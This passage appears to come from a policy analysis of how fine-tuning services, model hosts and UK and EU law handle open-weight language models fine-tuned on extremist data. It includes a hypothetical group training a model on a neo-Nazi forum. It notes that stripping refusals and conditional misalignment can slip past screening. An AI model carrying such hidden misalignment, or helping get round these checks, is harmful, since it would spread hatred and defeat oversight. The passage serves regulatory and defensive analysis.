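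### Fine-tuning services and hosting sites

A company that fine-tunes models for customers can inspect both the data and the result. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it said it would screen customers' training data with its moderation software and a GPT-4 system. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure service says the company checks the data for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm before training, then tests the fine-tuned model before the customer can use it.

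The second check is important because data that passes the first can still shift a model's politics, though the second check could miss conditional misalignment. These checks probably stop someone from uploading a forum's worst posts, but that person can still fine-tune an open-weight model on a rented or home computer, where nobody screens the data.

Hosting sites become involved only when someone wants to share the trained model. Hugging Face, the main site for open-weight models, has rules against hateful and harassing content, and can restrict access to a model or remove it. Its withdrawal of GPT-4chan shows that it will act in a notorious case. But a model with its refusals removed is not itself a hateful text, and a host can't tell from a file of parameters what the model will write, so it has to rely on the model's description, complaints or its own tests.

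Parliament could give hosts a stronger reason to act by attaching a condition from section 72 to Hall's offence. Under that section, an internet service that unknowingly stores a user's child-abuse image generator does not commit an offence if it removes the program promptly once it knows what it is. Hosts would not have to test every upload, but they could not ignore a well-founded complaint about a model built to spread hatred.

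### A private group with an open-weight model

Suppose five people in Britain download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on a neo-Nazi forum and share it through an encrypted chat group. Most of the rules above would not apply to them, because they are not selling to an American agency, offering a public service in China or building a high-risk system. California's law would not apply either if they kept the model among themselves.

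The EU's rules for general-purpose models would probably not cover people who fine-tune an existing model on extremist data, even if they worked in the EU. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a person who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Even GPT-4chan would have fallen far short. If its 134.5 million training posts averaged 50 tokens each, one pass through them would be about 6.7 billion tokens, less than 2% of the roughly 400 billion used to train GPT-J, the original model. The experiments on small data sets used far less. The threshold spares ordinary businesses a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of how harmful a modification is.

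The main constraint on the group would therefore be what the original developer had left out. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) calls data curation the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model after release. But curation would do little to stop these five, because they already have the forum.

Hall's offence would apply directly to the people responsible for such models, but he expects them to be hard to identify and often abroad. He also thinks that anyone caught running a set of terrorist chatbots in Britain would probably be committing other terrorist offences. If so, the new offence would matter most for people who build and distribute a hateful model but do nothing else they could be charged with.
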